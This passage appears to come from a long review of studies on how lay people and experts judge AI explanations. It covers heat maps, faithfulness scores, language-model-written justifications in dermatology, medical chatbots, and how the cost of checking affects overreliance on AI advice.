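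Väth and colleagues repeated the test of neuroscience text. Between 2008 and 2022 they gave the item about shared knowledge to 887 biology and biochemistry students, each of whom rated one version from −2 to 2. Among these students, adding the neuroscience text lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one, which went from −0.04 to 0.07.

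Their online study used all 18 topics and a scale from −3 to 3. The 430 participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. As in 2008, people with less expertise gave explanations higher ratings when they contained irrelevant neuroscience, and the effect shrank as expertise grew. Specialists instead rated bad explanations lower when they contained irrelevant neuroscience.

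But the specialists were no better than other participants at telling good explanations from bad. Across all participants, good explanations averaged only 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and some people with years in academia gave mere restatements two or three points. Only 84 of the participants were specialists. An earlier study by Hopkins and colleagues, which Väth and colleagues cite, found a much wider gap among experts, with 1.53 for good explanations and −0.66 for bad ones. Expertise seems to protect people from impressive words from their own field, but it is less clear whether it also helps them notice that an explanation explains nothing.

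### Butterflies and chest X-rays

Participants in these experiments judged whether an explanation of human behaviour was satisfying. An AI explanation also has to be faithful to the model. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) examined whether people judge explanations by their faithfulness or by their agreement with prior knowledge.

Researchers recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors and gave everyone three tasks. The students were lay users for X-rays and the doctors were lay users for butterflies, but a short lesson could make either group butterfly experts.

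| Task | What a person needs to know | Students | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female monarch butterfly | Males have black spots on the hindwings and thin veins | Taught | Not taught |
| Monarch or viceroy butterfly | Viceroys have a horizontal line on the hindwings | Taught | Taught |
| Lobar pneumonia or pneumothorax on a chest X-ray | Pneumonia turns part of the lung white; a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, leaves a darker region | Not taught | Knew from medical training |

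Participants imagined that a company or regulator had hired them to help decide which AI models to recommend. Each task had four images. For each one, participants first classified the image themselves, then saw a heat map and a faithfulness score for a model's prediction, and chose one of five answers from "reject the model" (−2) to "recommend the model" (2). The researchers told them that every image involved a different model and that all the models were 97% accurate.

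The faithfulness score assumes a simple stand-in for the real model, like the one LIME builds. It is the share of nearby inputs on which the two models agree:

Faithfulness score = nearby inputs on which both models give the same or a similar output ÷ all nearby inputs tested

If the simple model matches the real one on 95 of 100 slightly altered X-rays, the score is 0.95. Whoever calculates the score has to decide how much to alter the images and how close two outputs must be to count as a match, and both choices affect the result.

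For their experiment, Han and colleagues invented the models, drew the heat maps in Adobe Illustrator and assigned scores that were either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. This let them show every combination of a high or low score with a map that highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part.

The table gives the average change in the recommendation, in points, when one of these qualities improved and the other stayed the same. An asterisk marks a result that passed the paper's test for statistical significance.

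| What improved | Doctors, untaught (butterfly sex) | Students, untaught (X-rays) | Students, taught (butterfly sex) | Doctors (X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map became relevant, score high | −0.10 | 0.23 | 1.50* | 1.81* |
| Map became relevant, score low | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.05* | 1.11* |
| Score became high, map relevant | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Score became high, map irrelevant | 0.80* | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

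People who knew the subject relied mainly on the map. When both groups had learned to tell monarchs from viceroys, a relevant map raised their recommendations by 0.95 to 1.63 points, while a high score raised them by at most 0.30. Participants' own accounts fit this pattern. One doctor checked "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy". For the lungs, a student used the score because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct".

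This design's main strength is that it tested the same people on different tasks, and they changed their approach from one to the next. Students who had just learned about wing spots judged the maps by the spots, much as doctors judged X-rays by the anatomy, so judging this way doesn't take years of practice. Most people who know anything relevant, not only doctors, seem to judge an explanation by that knowledge.

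### How strong is the evidence about lay people?

Han and colleagues conclude that lay people base their trust on faithfulness. But only one of the four tests of this idea was significant, and the participants in that test were doctors looking at butterflies. The students looking at X-rays hardly responded to anything. On a scale from −2 to 2, a high score raised their recommendations by an average of about 0.2 points and a relevant map by about 0.1.

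The doctors may also have been influenced by the score. When the map highlighted the right part of the lung, a high score added 0.82 points to their recommendations, compared with 0.32 for the students. The effect on the doctors narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0026) because the researchers set a strict threshold to account for running 36 tests. The threshold should be 0.05 ÷ 36, or about 0.0014, although the paper prints 0.0001. With groups this small, missing the threshold does not show that the score had no effect.

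The researchers' rule for whose answers to count is also odd. They report keeping only the lay participants who had misclassified all four images in a task. Someone guessing between two options would get all four wrong only about once in 16 attempts, so these participants may have had a definite but mistaken idea of what to look for, rather than no idea.

Even if the lay result is real, it depended on a faithfulness score that users of real tools seldom see. Han and colleagues devised the score because they knew of no simple single-number measure of faithfulness, and they explained to participants how to read it. A patient who receives only a heat map or a paragraph of text has no comparable score, so they could not choose to judge the explanation by its faithfulness. The experiment also measured how much participants said they trusted imaginary models, not whether anyone would follow a wrong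 diagnosis.

The finding is sometimes reported without these limits. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, reports that lay people base their trust on faithfulness and domain experts on agreement with prior knowledge. It mentions none of the study's weaknesses and recommends training programmes for all users.

### A faithful explanation of a bad model

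Han and colleagues write that the lay participants "correctly focus on explanation faithfulness". This is only partly right, because a faithful explanation can give people a strong reason to reject a model.

Suppose a buyer suspects that a model recognises a pneumothorax by the plastic drain that doctors insert to treat one. A heat map can help the buyer check this only if it is faithful, meaning that it highlights the parts of the image the model actually used.

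| | Map highlights the lung | Map highlights the drain |
|---|---|---|
| High faithfulness score | The model probably uses the lung, which is a reason to trust it | The model probably uses the drain, which is a reason to reject it |
| Low faithfulness score | Almost no evidence about the model | Almost no evidence about the model |

Someone who understood both qualities would therefore be most favourable to a relevant map with a high score and least favourable to an irrelevant map with a high score. The two low-score cases would fall in between, with little to choose between them. (An unexpected region isn't always a fault, since a model may have found a real sign of disease that doctors don't know about, but it does call for an investigation.)

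By this standard, the one significant lay result was a mistake. The untaught doctors were 0.80 points more favourable to a model when the score was high and the map highlighted the wrong part of the butterfly. They could not have known it was the wrong part. But the high score meant only that the map was accurate, and they may have taken it as a rating of the model.

The experts made a different mistake: they credited the model with reasoning they had no grounds to think it had used. The doctors were right to prefer a relevant map when the score was high. But on X-rays, a relevant map added 1.11 points even when a very low score showed that the map had almost no relation to the model's behaviour.

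### When an expert's own knowledge is a good check

Experts can use their knowledge to check a diagnosis when the explanation points to something in the patient that they can inspect. If a system reports a pneumothorax and highlights one region of the image, a radiologist can look there for the darker area that air around the lung produces. If the region looks normal, she has a reason to doubt the diagnosis, whether or not the system relied on that region. Similarly, a dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border.

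A match between the explanation and what the dermatologist sees is weaker evidence than a mismatch. The mole may well have an irregular border and still be harmless, and if the explanation lists only the signs of melanoma, the dermatologist has to find the signs against it.

The radiologist can't tell from her knowledge of lungs how the model reached its answer, which matters when she wants to predict how well it will work on other patients. Suppose the developers tested the model at a hospital where 90 of every 100 X-rays with a pneumothorax already showed a drain. A model that detects only drains would find 90 of them. In an emergency department where only 10 of every 100 patients with the condition have had a drain inserted, it would find 10. If the heat maps at the first hospital had wrongly highlighted the lung each time, every radiologist who looked at them would have been satisfied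 and had no warning of the failure.

An explanation with a high faithfulness score may still be wrong about how the model works. Suppose the score was calculated only from X-rays altered to hide both the lung and the drain. A simple model that relied on the lung could then match a real model that relied on the drain. Hiding the drain alone would reveal the difference.

Most doctors who use AI are making decisions about a patient, and it is sensible for them to check an explanation against what they know. Participants in Han and colleagues' experiment instead had to approve or reject models. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how doctors might go wrong when serving on a committee that buys software than when treating a patient.

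### What does an AI background change?

Knowing how AI works can itself lead people to misjudge whether an explanation is faithful. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The two groups were similar in age and level of education.

Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made identical moves, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing, and differed only in their explanations. One gave reasons in ordinary language, such as needing to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its actions, for example "I will stand still." The third displayed five unlabelled numbers.

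The numbers were Q-values, a program's estimates of how much future reward each possible move will bring. The robots made the move with the highest value. Q-values show which move the program rates best but not why. Nobody told the participants what the numbers were.

Participants then ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, their confidence in each robot, and their willingness to give it a second chance. The robot that gave reasons ranked first overall in both groups. The AI students were more inclined than people without an AI background to favour the numbers, and less inclined to favour the plain announcements.

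The AI students found the robot that gave numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its actions, but they rated it as more intelligent. Many assumed that numbers meant an algorithm was at work, even though all three robots used the same one. Some believed they could use the numbers to find faults. "As an engineer, I want to fix things," one wrote. A small minority worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest value, but many others valued the numbers without knowing what they meant.

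People without an AI background were impressed for almost the opposite reason. One of them wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." On every other measure, this group preferred the robot that announced its actions to the one with numbers. The announcements gave no reasons, but several people were reassured to see the robot do what it had said it would do.

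The study compared students on an AI course, who are not professional engineers, with people recruited online, who probably differed from them in more than their knowledge of AI. The rankings also measure preferences, not whether anyone would rely on a robot that was about to fail. Still, both groups overvalued unexplained numbers, which is a reason for caution about showing faithfulness scores to the public.

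Neither group's favourite explanation was the most direct account of how the robots made their decisions. Only the numbers came directly from the process that chose the moves. The reasons came from a separate language system that the researchers had built to produce plausible explanations, as if a person had made the same moves and were thinking aloud.

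## Are lay users misled by wrong AI advice more than experts?

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin conditions from photographs with an AI system's help. They concluded that wrong advice misled the lay people, especially when a language model explained it, and had almost no effect on the doctors.

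*Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department. The main journal results, as reported in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), match the preprint's for both groups. The more detailed statistics below come from the preprint.

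### How four kinds of help changed lay people's answers

After a short lesson on the ABCDE signs and two practice questions, each lay participant judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI system was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. Xu and colleagues showed everyone the system's predictions, and randomly assigned people to see them with only a confidence score, with a heat map, with three similar photographs that had the same label, or with a few lines of text.

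An image classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave GPT-4V each photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked for the reasons in short bullet points. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached its diagnosis, so its explanations could match the classifier's real reasons only by chance.

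In half of the experimental conditions, called human-first, people answered both before and after they saw the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% on average. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

| Help | AI right (10 images) | AI wrong (2 images) | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
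| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, apart from small rounding differences. For the text, (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 is about 7.7. A wrong verdict lowered accuracy more than a right one raised it, but right verdicts were five times as common.

This imbalance can arise even if people believe right advice more readily than wrong advice. Suppose people working alone would have got 70 of every 100 images right, whether or not the AI was right about them. Right advice could then correct at most 30 answers, and with the text it corrected about 13, or 45% of them. Wrong advice could spoil up to 70, and it spoiled about 21, or 30%. On these assumptions, people lost more from wrong advice mainly because they had more right answers to lose. The estimate is rough, because images that fool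 a classifier may also be unusually hard for people.

Almost all of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The AI helped people avoid some false alarms, but there is no good evidence that it helped them find more melanomas.

### How accurate must the AI be for the text to help?

Compared with the bare prediction, the text added 4.8 points when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If these effects stay the same however accurate the AI is, the text and the bare prediction do equally well when

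4.8 × p = 6.5 × (1 − p)

where p is the share of cases in which the AI is right. This gives p = 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 58%. The same method gives the average change in accuracy, in points, for AI systems of different quality.

| AI accuracy | With the text | With the bare prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +10.0 | +6.3 |
| 70% | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| 60% | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 50% | −3.9 | −3.0 |

When the AI is right 60% of the time, people do slightly better with the text than with the bare prediction, but they would do better still with no AI. The AI must be right about 61% of the time to help people who see the text, and about 63% to help those who see only the prediction. The text is therefore the better choice for any system accurate enough to use, if average accuracy is the only criterion.

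Average accuracy counts every mistake equally. If 100 people each judged the experiment's 12 images, adding the text to the prediction would prevent about 48 mistakes and cause about 13 new ones. The text would do more harm than good if the new mistakes were, on average, more than 3.7 times as harmful as the prevented ones. This could happen if the new mistakes were mostly missed melanomas and the prevented ones were mostly false alarms.

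The effects would probably also change over time. People who used a system that was often wrong might learn to check it, and would then lose less when it failed. They might also stop following its correct advice.

The 58% figure is also statistically uncertain. Compared with the bare prediction, the text did not significantly improve accuracy when the AI was right (p = 0.183) or reduce it when the AI was wrong (p = 0.108), but it did significantly widen the gap between the two cases. With the bare prediction, the change in accuracy was 23.2 points better when the AI was right than when it was wrong, and with the text it was 34.5 points better. Someone who ignored the AI would show no gap on average, so the wider gap suggests that people followed the AI more closely. The difference between the two gaps was 11.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 21.6, so the text's extra influence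 could be very small or almost twice the estimate.

### Poor explanations and misplaced confidence

Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people who saw text gained about 9 points more than those who saw similar photographs and about 12 more than those who saw heat maps. They accepted a right answer for poor reasons, which did no harm on those images but is a bad habit. GPT-4V wrote each text once, and the researchers did not select or refine the results, although DHInsights describes the poor explanations as intentionally low in quality.

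Even when the AI's wrong advice came with explanations that the dermatologists had rated highly, people who saw text lost 12 points more than people who saw heat maps.

Xu and colleagues found few invented signs in the texts. More often, the texts cited genuine criteria that were only partly or unclearly visible in the photograph. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the text described the mole's mismatched halves. Participants had just learned that asymmetry is a sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too.

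Seeing the AI's answer raised lay people's confidence by 1.9 percentage points, whether they saw the text or the bare prediction. But when the AI was wrong, confidence was a worse guide to accuracy among people who saw text than among the others. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people who saw text were more confident about their wrong answers.

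GPT-4V, which is now an old model, wrote all of these texts. The researchers ran the lay study in spring 2024, and they acknowledge that their instructions may have made the model's tone more confident. The instructions told it to give only the criteria it was certain of, so it could not express doubts about the verdict. A newer model might describe moles more accurately and also write more persuasively. If its instructions allowed it to disagree with the classifier, it might warn people about some of the classifier's mistakes.

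### What happened to the doctors

The 153 primary care doctors had a much harder task. They saw a photograph without a medical history and typed up to three possible diagnoses, with a list of 445 skin diseases to help complete their entries. Most images showed eczema, Lyme disease, a skin lymphoma or pityriasis rosea, a rash that usually clears up without treatment. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

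Without help, the doctors' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was correct in 16.1%. After they saw the AI's answer, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The doctors gained least from the text explanation, which raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, although this difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw.

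The text may have made the doctors' confidence a better indicator of their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.494 for doctors who saw text and 0.084 for doctors without AI help. These correlations seem to compare doctors with one another. If so, they show that more accurate doctors were more confident, but not whether any doctor knew which of their own diagnoses were right.

### Why the doctors had little to lose

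Wrong advice could lower the doctors' accuracy by at most 11.5 points, because they started at 11.5%, while the lay participants started at about 70%. At the experiment's rate of 2.5 wrong suggestions each, a group of 25 doctors would receive about 62, and alone they would have diagnosed about seven of those cases correctly. If wrong advice caused them to lose 30% of those correct answers, as in the rough estimate for lay people who saw text, the group would lose about two. The study could easily have missed an effect of that size, because its 153 doctors were spread over eight combinations of explanation and order, an average of 19 in each.

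Accuracy also doesn't capture most of the ways a doctor could follow wrong advice. The mole task had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer must have given up the right one. But suppose a patient has Lyme disease, and the doctor first suspects psoriasis, then changes the diagnosis to eczema because the AI suggests it. The doctor has followed wrong advice, but accuracy stays the same because both diagnoses were wrong. A better measure of overreliance would be how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues give examples of doctors who did this.

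The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice doesn't show that the doctors were generally less responsive to AI either. With the bare prediction, the change in accuracy was 34.9 points better when the AI was right than when it was wrong for doctors, and 23.2 points better for lay participants. With the text, the gap was about 22 points for doctors and 34.5 for lay participants. Almost all of the doctors' gap came from right advice, because right advice could raise their accuracy a lot and wrong advice could lower it only a little.

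The doctors also left much of the good advice unused. The AI gave the correct diagnosis in about 79% of cases, but after seeing its answer, the doctors put the correct diagnosis first in about 33%. They therefore ranked at most about two-fifths of its correct suggestions first. One of their three diagnoses was correct in about 60% of cases, so they were much more willing to include a suggestion lower down. Some of their apparent resistance to wrong advice may have been reluctance to let any advice replace their first choice.

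### What the medical students add

Because the two tasks were not comparable, Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as "deferential" if they gave correct final answers only when the AI was right. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among people who said they knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

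The doctors and students did the same task, so a difference in task difficulty can't explain this result. But medical students are not lay people, no lay participants attempted the doctors' task, and no doctors judged the moles. The result is therefore evidence about people with more or less medical training, but not about people with none. The students also differed from the doctors in ways that statistical adjustment may not account for, such as why they volunteered.

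Another problem is that the definition of "deferential" includes people who would have missed the AI's wrong cases without any help. On the mole task, someone who ignores the AI and is right 70% of the time has a 9% chance of missing both images the AI got wrong (0.3 × 0.3). On the doctors' task, someone whose first diagnosis is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of missing two such cases (0.885 × 0.885), so a doctor who never looked at the AI's answer would usually count as deferential. If the students were worse at diagnosing skin disease than the doctors, more of them would get this label even if both groups relied on the AI equally.

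The same problem affects another of the study's findings. Before they saw the AI's answer, the deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. This may be true, but the definition of "deferential" produces some of the difference, because someone who is right 60% of the time alone has a 16% chance of getting both images wrong, while someone who is right 80% of the time has a 4% chance.

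In the preprint, participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were deferential less often than doctors and students with one to three years, by 16.4 points. Those with five to 10 years, or more than 20, did not differ reliably from the one-to-three-year group. The preprint therefore does not show a steady trend, although Columbia DBMI reports that the doctors' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience".

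Performance on three trick puzzles was a clearer predictor. In one, participants had to work out how long a patch of mould takes to cover half a loaf of bread if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole loaf in 40 days. (The answer is 39 days, though many people say 20.) For each extra point on this test, the share of participants who were deferential was 4.4 percentage points lower (p < 0.001). A habit of questioning the first answer that comes to mind, and not only medical knowledge, may therefore protect people from wrong advice.

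Other experiments, including some with chest X-rays and mammograms, have found doctors easier to mislead, and the doctors in Xu and colleagues' study may have deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first. Aranzazu Vinas, Fernando Blanco and Helena Matute asked 223 doctors to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven new drug. An AI system classed each fictional patient as more or less likely to respond, and the doctors later learned whether the patient had recovered. According to Khusainov's *Doctors Continued to Trust Mistaken AI Prompts* (2026), a Russian news report, the doctors often kept following wrong classifications even when the patients' outcomes contradicted them. In one of the two experiments, they failed to notice that the drug did not work at all.

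These doctors knew nothing about the disease or the drug beforehand, so their training gave them little to check the AI against. They had to learn from the recoveries they saw, as anyone else would. Medical expertise may protect doctors from wrong AI advice only on questions they already know something about.

### When lay people don't benefit from good advice

Lay people can also fail to benefit from an AI system that can produce the right answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the best response to each of the ten scenarios,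 and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best response 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

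The conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost.

| Stage | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the full scenario | 91–99% |
| The model talks to a participant | 66–73% |
| The participant gives a final answer | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss occurred because people left out important symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors are trained to ask for what a patient leaves out, but the models often did not get the information they needed.

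The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, at least half of the participants left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Like Carl in the earlier example, they mainly struggled to tell good advice from bad. Under-reliance doesn't fully explain this, because accepting every suggestion would have meant accepting mostly wrong ones.

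Lay people in Xu and colleagues' study only had to accept or reject a single verdict from a classifier that already had the photograph. Those in Bean and colleagues' study had to decide what to tell the model and which of its several suggestions to keep. Lay people who rely too much on a clear verdict may therefore get very little from a conversation with a model.

Bean and colleagues used models from 2024 and imaginary symptoms. Newer models may ask better questions, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms more fully or may be too worried to think clearly. Higher scores on medical exams would not show that newer models help users more, because the models in the study sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions where their users scored below 20%. Tests with simulated patients also overestimated how well users did. A language model playing the patient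 named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time with help from the same models.

No doctors took part in the study, so it can't show whether experts would have made better use of the same conversations. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors who used a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

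## Why do explanations persuade people who cannot check them?

Lay people judging moles followed the AI more closely when a language model explained the AI's verdict, even though the model justified wrong verdicts as readily as right ones. Still, accepting an explanation unchecked can be reasonable if checking would take a lot of effort and probably wouldn't reveal a mistake.

### When is checking worth the effort?

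Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, perhaps without being aware of it. They describe this trade-off in words, but a simple version fits on one line. A person checks when

p × q × V > C

Here p is the chance that the AI is wrong, q is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, V is the value of catching it, and C is the effort of checking. Whether a person checks depends on what they believe these quantities to be.

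Suppose a mole-checking system is wrong in one case in ten, and avoiding a mistake is worth 100 minutes of the user's time. A dermatologist can compare the system's explanation with the mole in half a minute, and would catch nine in ten of its mistakes. Her expected gain from that half minute is 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 minutes, so she checks.

A lay user who does not know what a dangerous border looks like would catch none of the mistakes, so q and the expected gain are both zero, however high the stakes. Another user might be able to catch half of the mistakes after an hour's reading. The expected gain would be 5 minutes if avoiding a mistake were worth 100 minutes, and 100 minutes if it were worth 2,000, so only the higher stakes would justify the hour. Higher stakes can therefore make people check, but only if they are able to catch mistakes.

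An explanation can make checking seem more or less worthwhile. An outline around the suspicious part of the border makes checking quicker, while a convincing paragraph may make the AI seem less likely to be wrong. If the paragraph persuaded the dermatologist that the system erred only once in 1,000 cases, her expected gain from checking would fall to about five seconds and she would stop checking too, even though the system would be no more accurate.

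### What happened in the mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named one exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a path to that exit, and when its answer was wrong, the path went through a wall. The mazes were small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50).

| What the researchers changed | What happened to overreliance |
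|---|---|
| Added a highlighted path to small or medium mazes | No clear change |
| Added a highlighted path to large mazes | It fell |
| Gave the path in words ("left, up, right...") | Higher than with the highlighted path, and no different from the bare answer |
| Turned the path blue after it crossed a wall | None at all, among 15 people |
| Paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct large maze | It fell |

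The written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path. The results differed because following the directions took more work, since people had to trace them through the maze step by step.

In a last experiment, 76 people repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only an answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment to find out how many credits people would give up for the explanation. People gave up more when the explanation saved them more work. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

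These results are good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable, but explanations are unusually easy to check in mazes. Everybody knows that a path can't go through a wall, so anyone who followed the highlighted path could find the mistake. A heat map of a mole contains nothing that would reveal a mistake so plainly. The highlighted paths also showed every step to the AI's answer, whereas a feature attribution gives only a rough idea of what influenced a prediction.

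### Hard work and hard judgements

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) later found almost the opposite pattern. In its experiment, 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each one described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI system suggested a profession, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the suggestion. The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the AI got wrong.

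They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI to help them:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

where a is the share of people who gave the most popular answer. If 84% agree, the difficulty is 0.2. If only 52% agree, it is 0.6. The score reaches 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions.

When the AI was wrong about an easy biography, people who saw highlights agreed with it less often than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies became harder, and for the hardest ones the highlights seemed to make people agree slightly more often. In the mazes, by contrast, highlights had helped only with the hardest problems.

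The two experiments' results can both be right because the tasks were hard in different ways. A large maze takes more work than a small one, but it has a single answer that anyone can confirm. A puzzling biography takes no longer to read than an obvious one, but several answers look plausible, and more effort may not settle which is right. In the inequality, the large mazes increased the effort of working without help, while the puzzling biographies lowered the chance that checking would reveal anything. Medical diagnosis is often hard in the same way as the biographies.

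But the evidence from the biographies is modest. The difference between easy and hard cases was barely significant (p = 0.039). When Zhang and colleagues compared each group with the answers people had given without AI, the increase in agreement with the wrong answer did not differ reliably between the two groups at any level of difficulty. Participants also earned only a penny for each correct answer, so they had little reason to check.

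### Forming an opinion from the explanation

Experts can compare an explanation with a diagnosis they have already made, but lay users often don't have one, so they use the explanation to form it.

In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) tested what happens when people lack such knowledge. They showed 96 English speakers a neural network's readings of handwritten numerals and asked whether each reading was correct. Half of the numerals were the familiar 0 to 9, and half were in the script of Kannada, an Indian language the researchers expected participants not to know. Every reading came with three similar examples from the network's training data. Participants also saw a standard form of each numeral before they began.

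| | Familiar numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct readings that people recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong readings that people recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |

People seem to have missed the errors because they didn't know how much a Kannada numeral can vary before it becomes a different one, not because they made too little effort. They spent about 15.4 seconds on each wrong reading, whether the numerals were Kannada or familiar, and less time on the correct ones.

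Ford and Keane conclude that the examples helped people recognise correct readings of unfamiliar numerals but didn't help with errors. Their experiment can't show that the examples helped, because everyone saw them. An earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues, which Ford and Keane describe, included a group that saw no examples, but it used only familiar numerals. People who saw examples still recognised the network's errors as errors, but rated them as less wrong than the other group did.

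*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of how people decide to override an AI system, in which 26 participants thought aloud. They judged either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which profession a biography described. They decided 16 cases alone, then again with AI advice, which was wrong in six cases. For half of the cases, they saw the weight of each feature. For the other half, they saw two similar cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

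People overrode the AI for three main reasons. Some already had a strong opinion, like the participant who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored a prediction to the contrary. Others objected to something in the explanation, such as too much weight on a person's age. Still others saw a sign that the AI was unreliable, most often that it had been wrong about the similar cases.

People with only a weak opinion tended to study the explanation more closely. If they found nothing wrong with it, or couldn't make sense of it, they usually accepted the AI's answer. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people overrely on AI mostly to save effort, because these people made the effort but had nothing to test the explanation against.

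The table pools both tasks and shows how often people ended up with the right answer when the AI was wrong.

| First answer, without AI | With feature weights | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

Almost nobody who started out wrong corrected themselves when shown feature weights. People shown similar cases did better, probably because they could check the AI's answer against them. If the AI had misjudged both similar cases, a reader could doubt its current answer without knowing much about salaries. In this study, it had never misjudged both when its advice was right. Feature weights showed only what the AI had considered. One participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less".

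The sample was small, and most participants had experience of machine learning, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Having an answer of one's own is also weaker protection than this account suggests. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) asked 136 people, many of them from birdwatching and conservation groups, to identify birds before and after seeing an AI system's suggestion. Some saw three similar photographs as the explanation. When the more skilled participants had named the right bird and the AI named a wrong one, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs didn't match the AI's suggestion, but only 29% of the time if all three did.

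### Answers that read well

Readers of a heat map have to work out what a bright patch means, but a language model's explanation states the meaning in complete sentences, usually without expressing doubt. Such an explanation may persuade people simply because it is easy to follow and leaves no obvious questions unanswered.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation. The researchers got these explanations by asking ChatGPT why a particular answer was correct, whether or not it was.

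| | Bare answer | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% |
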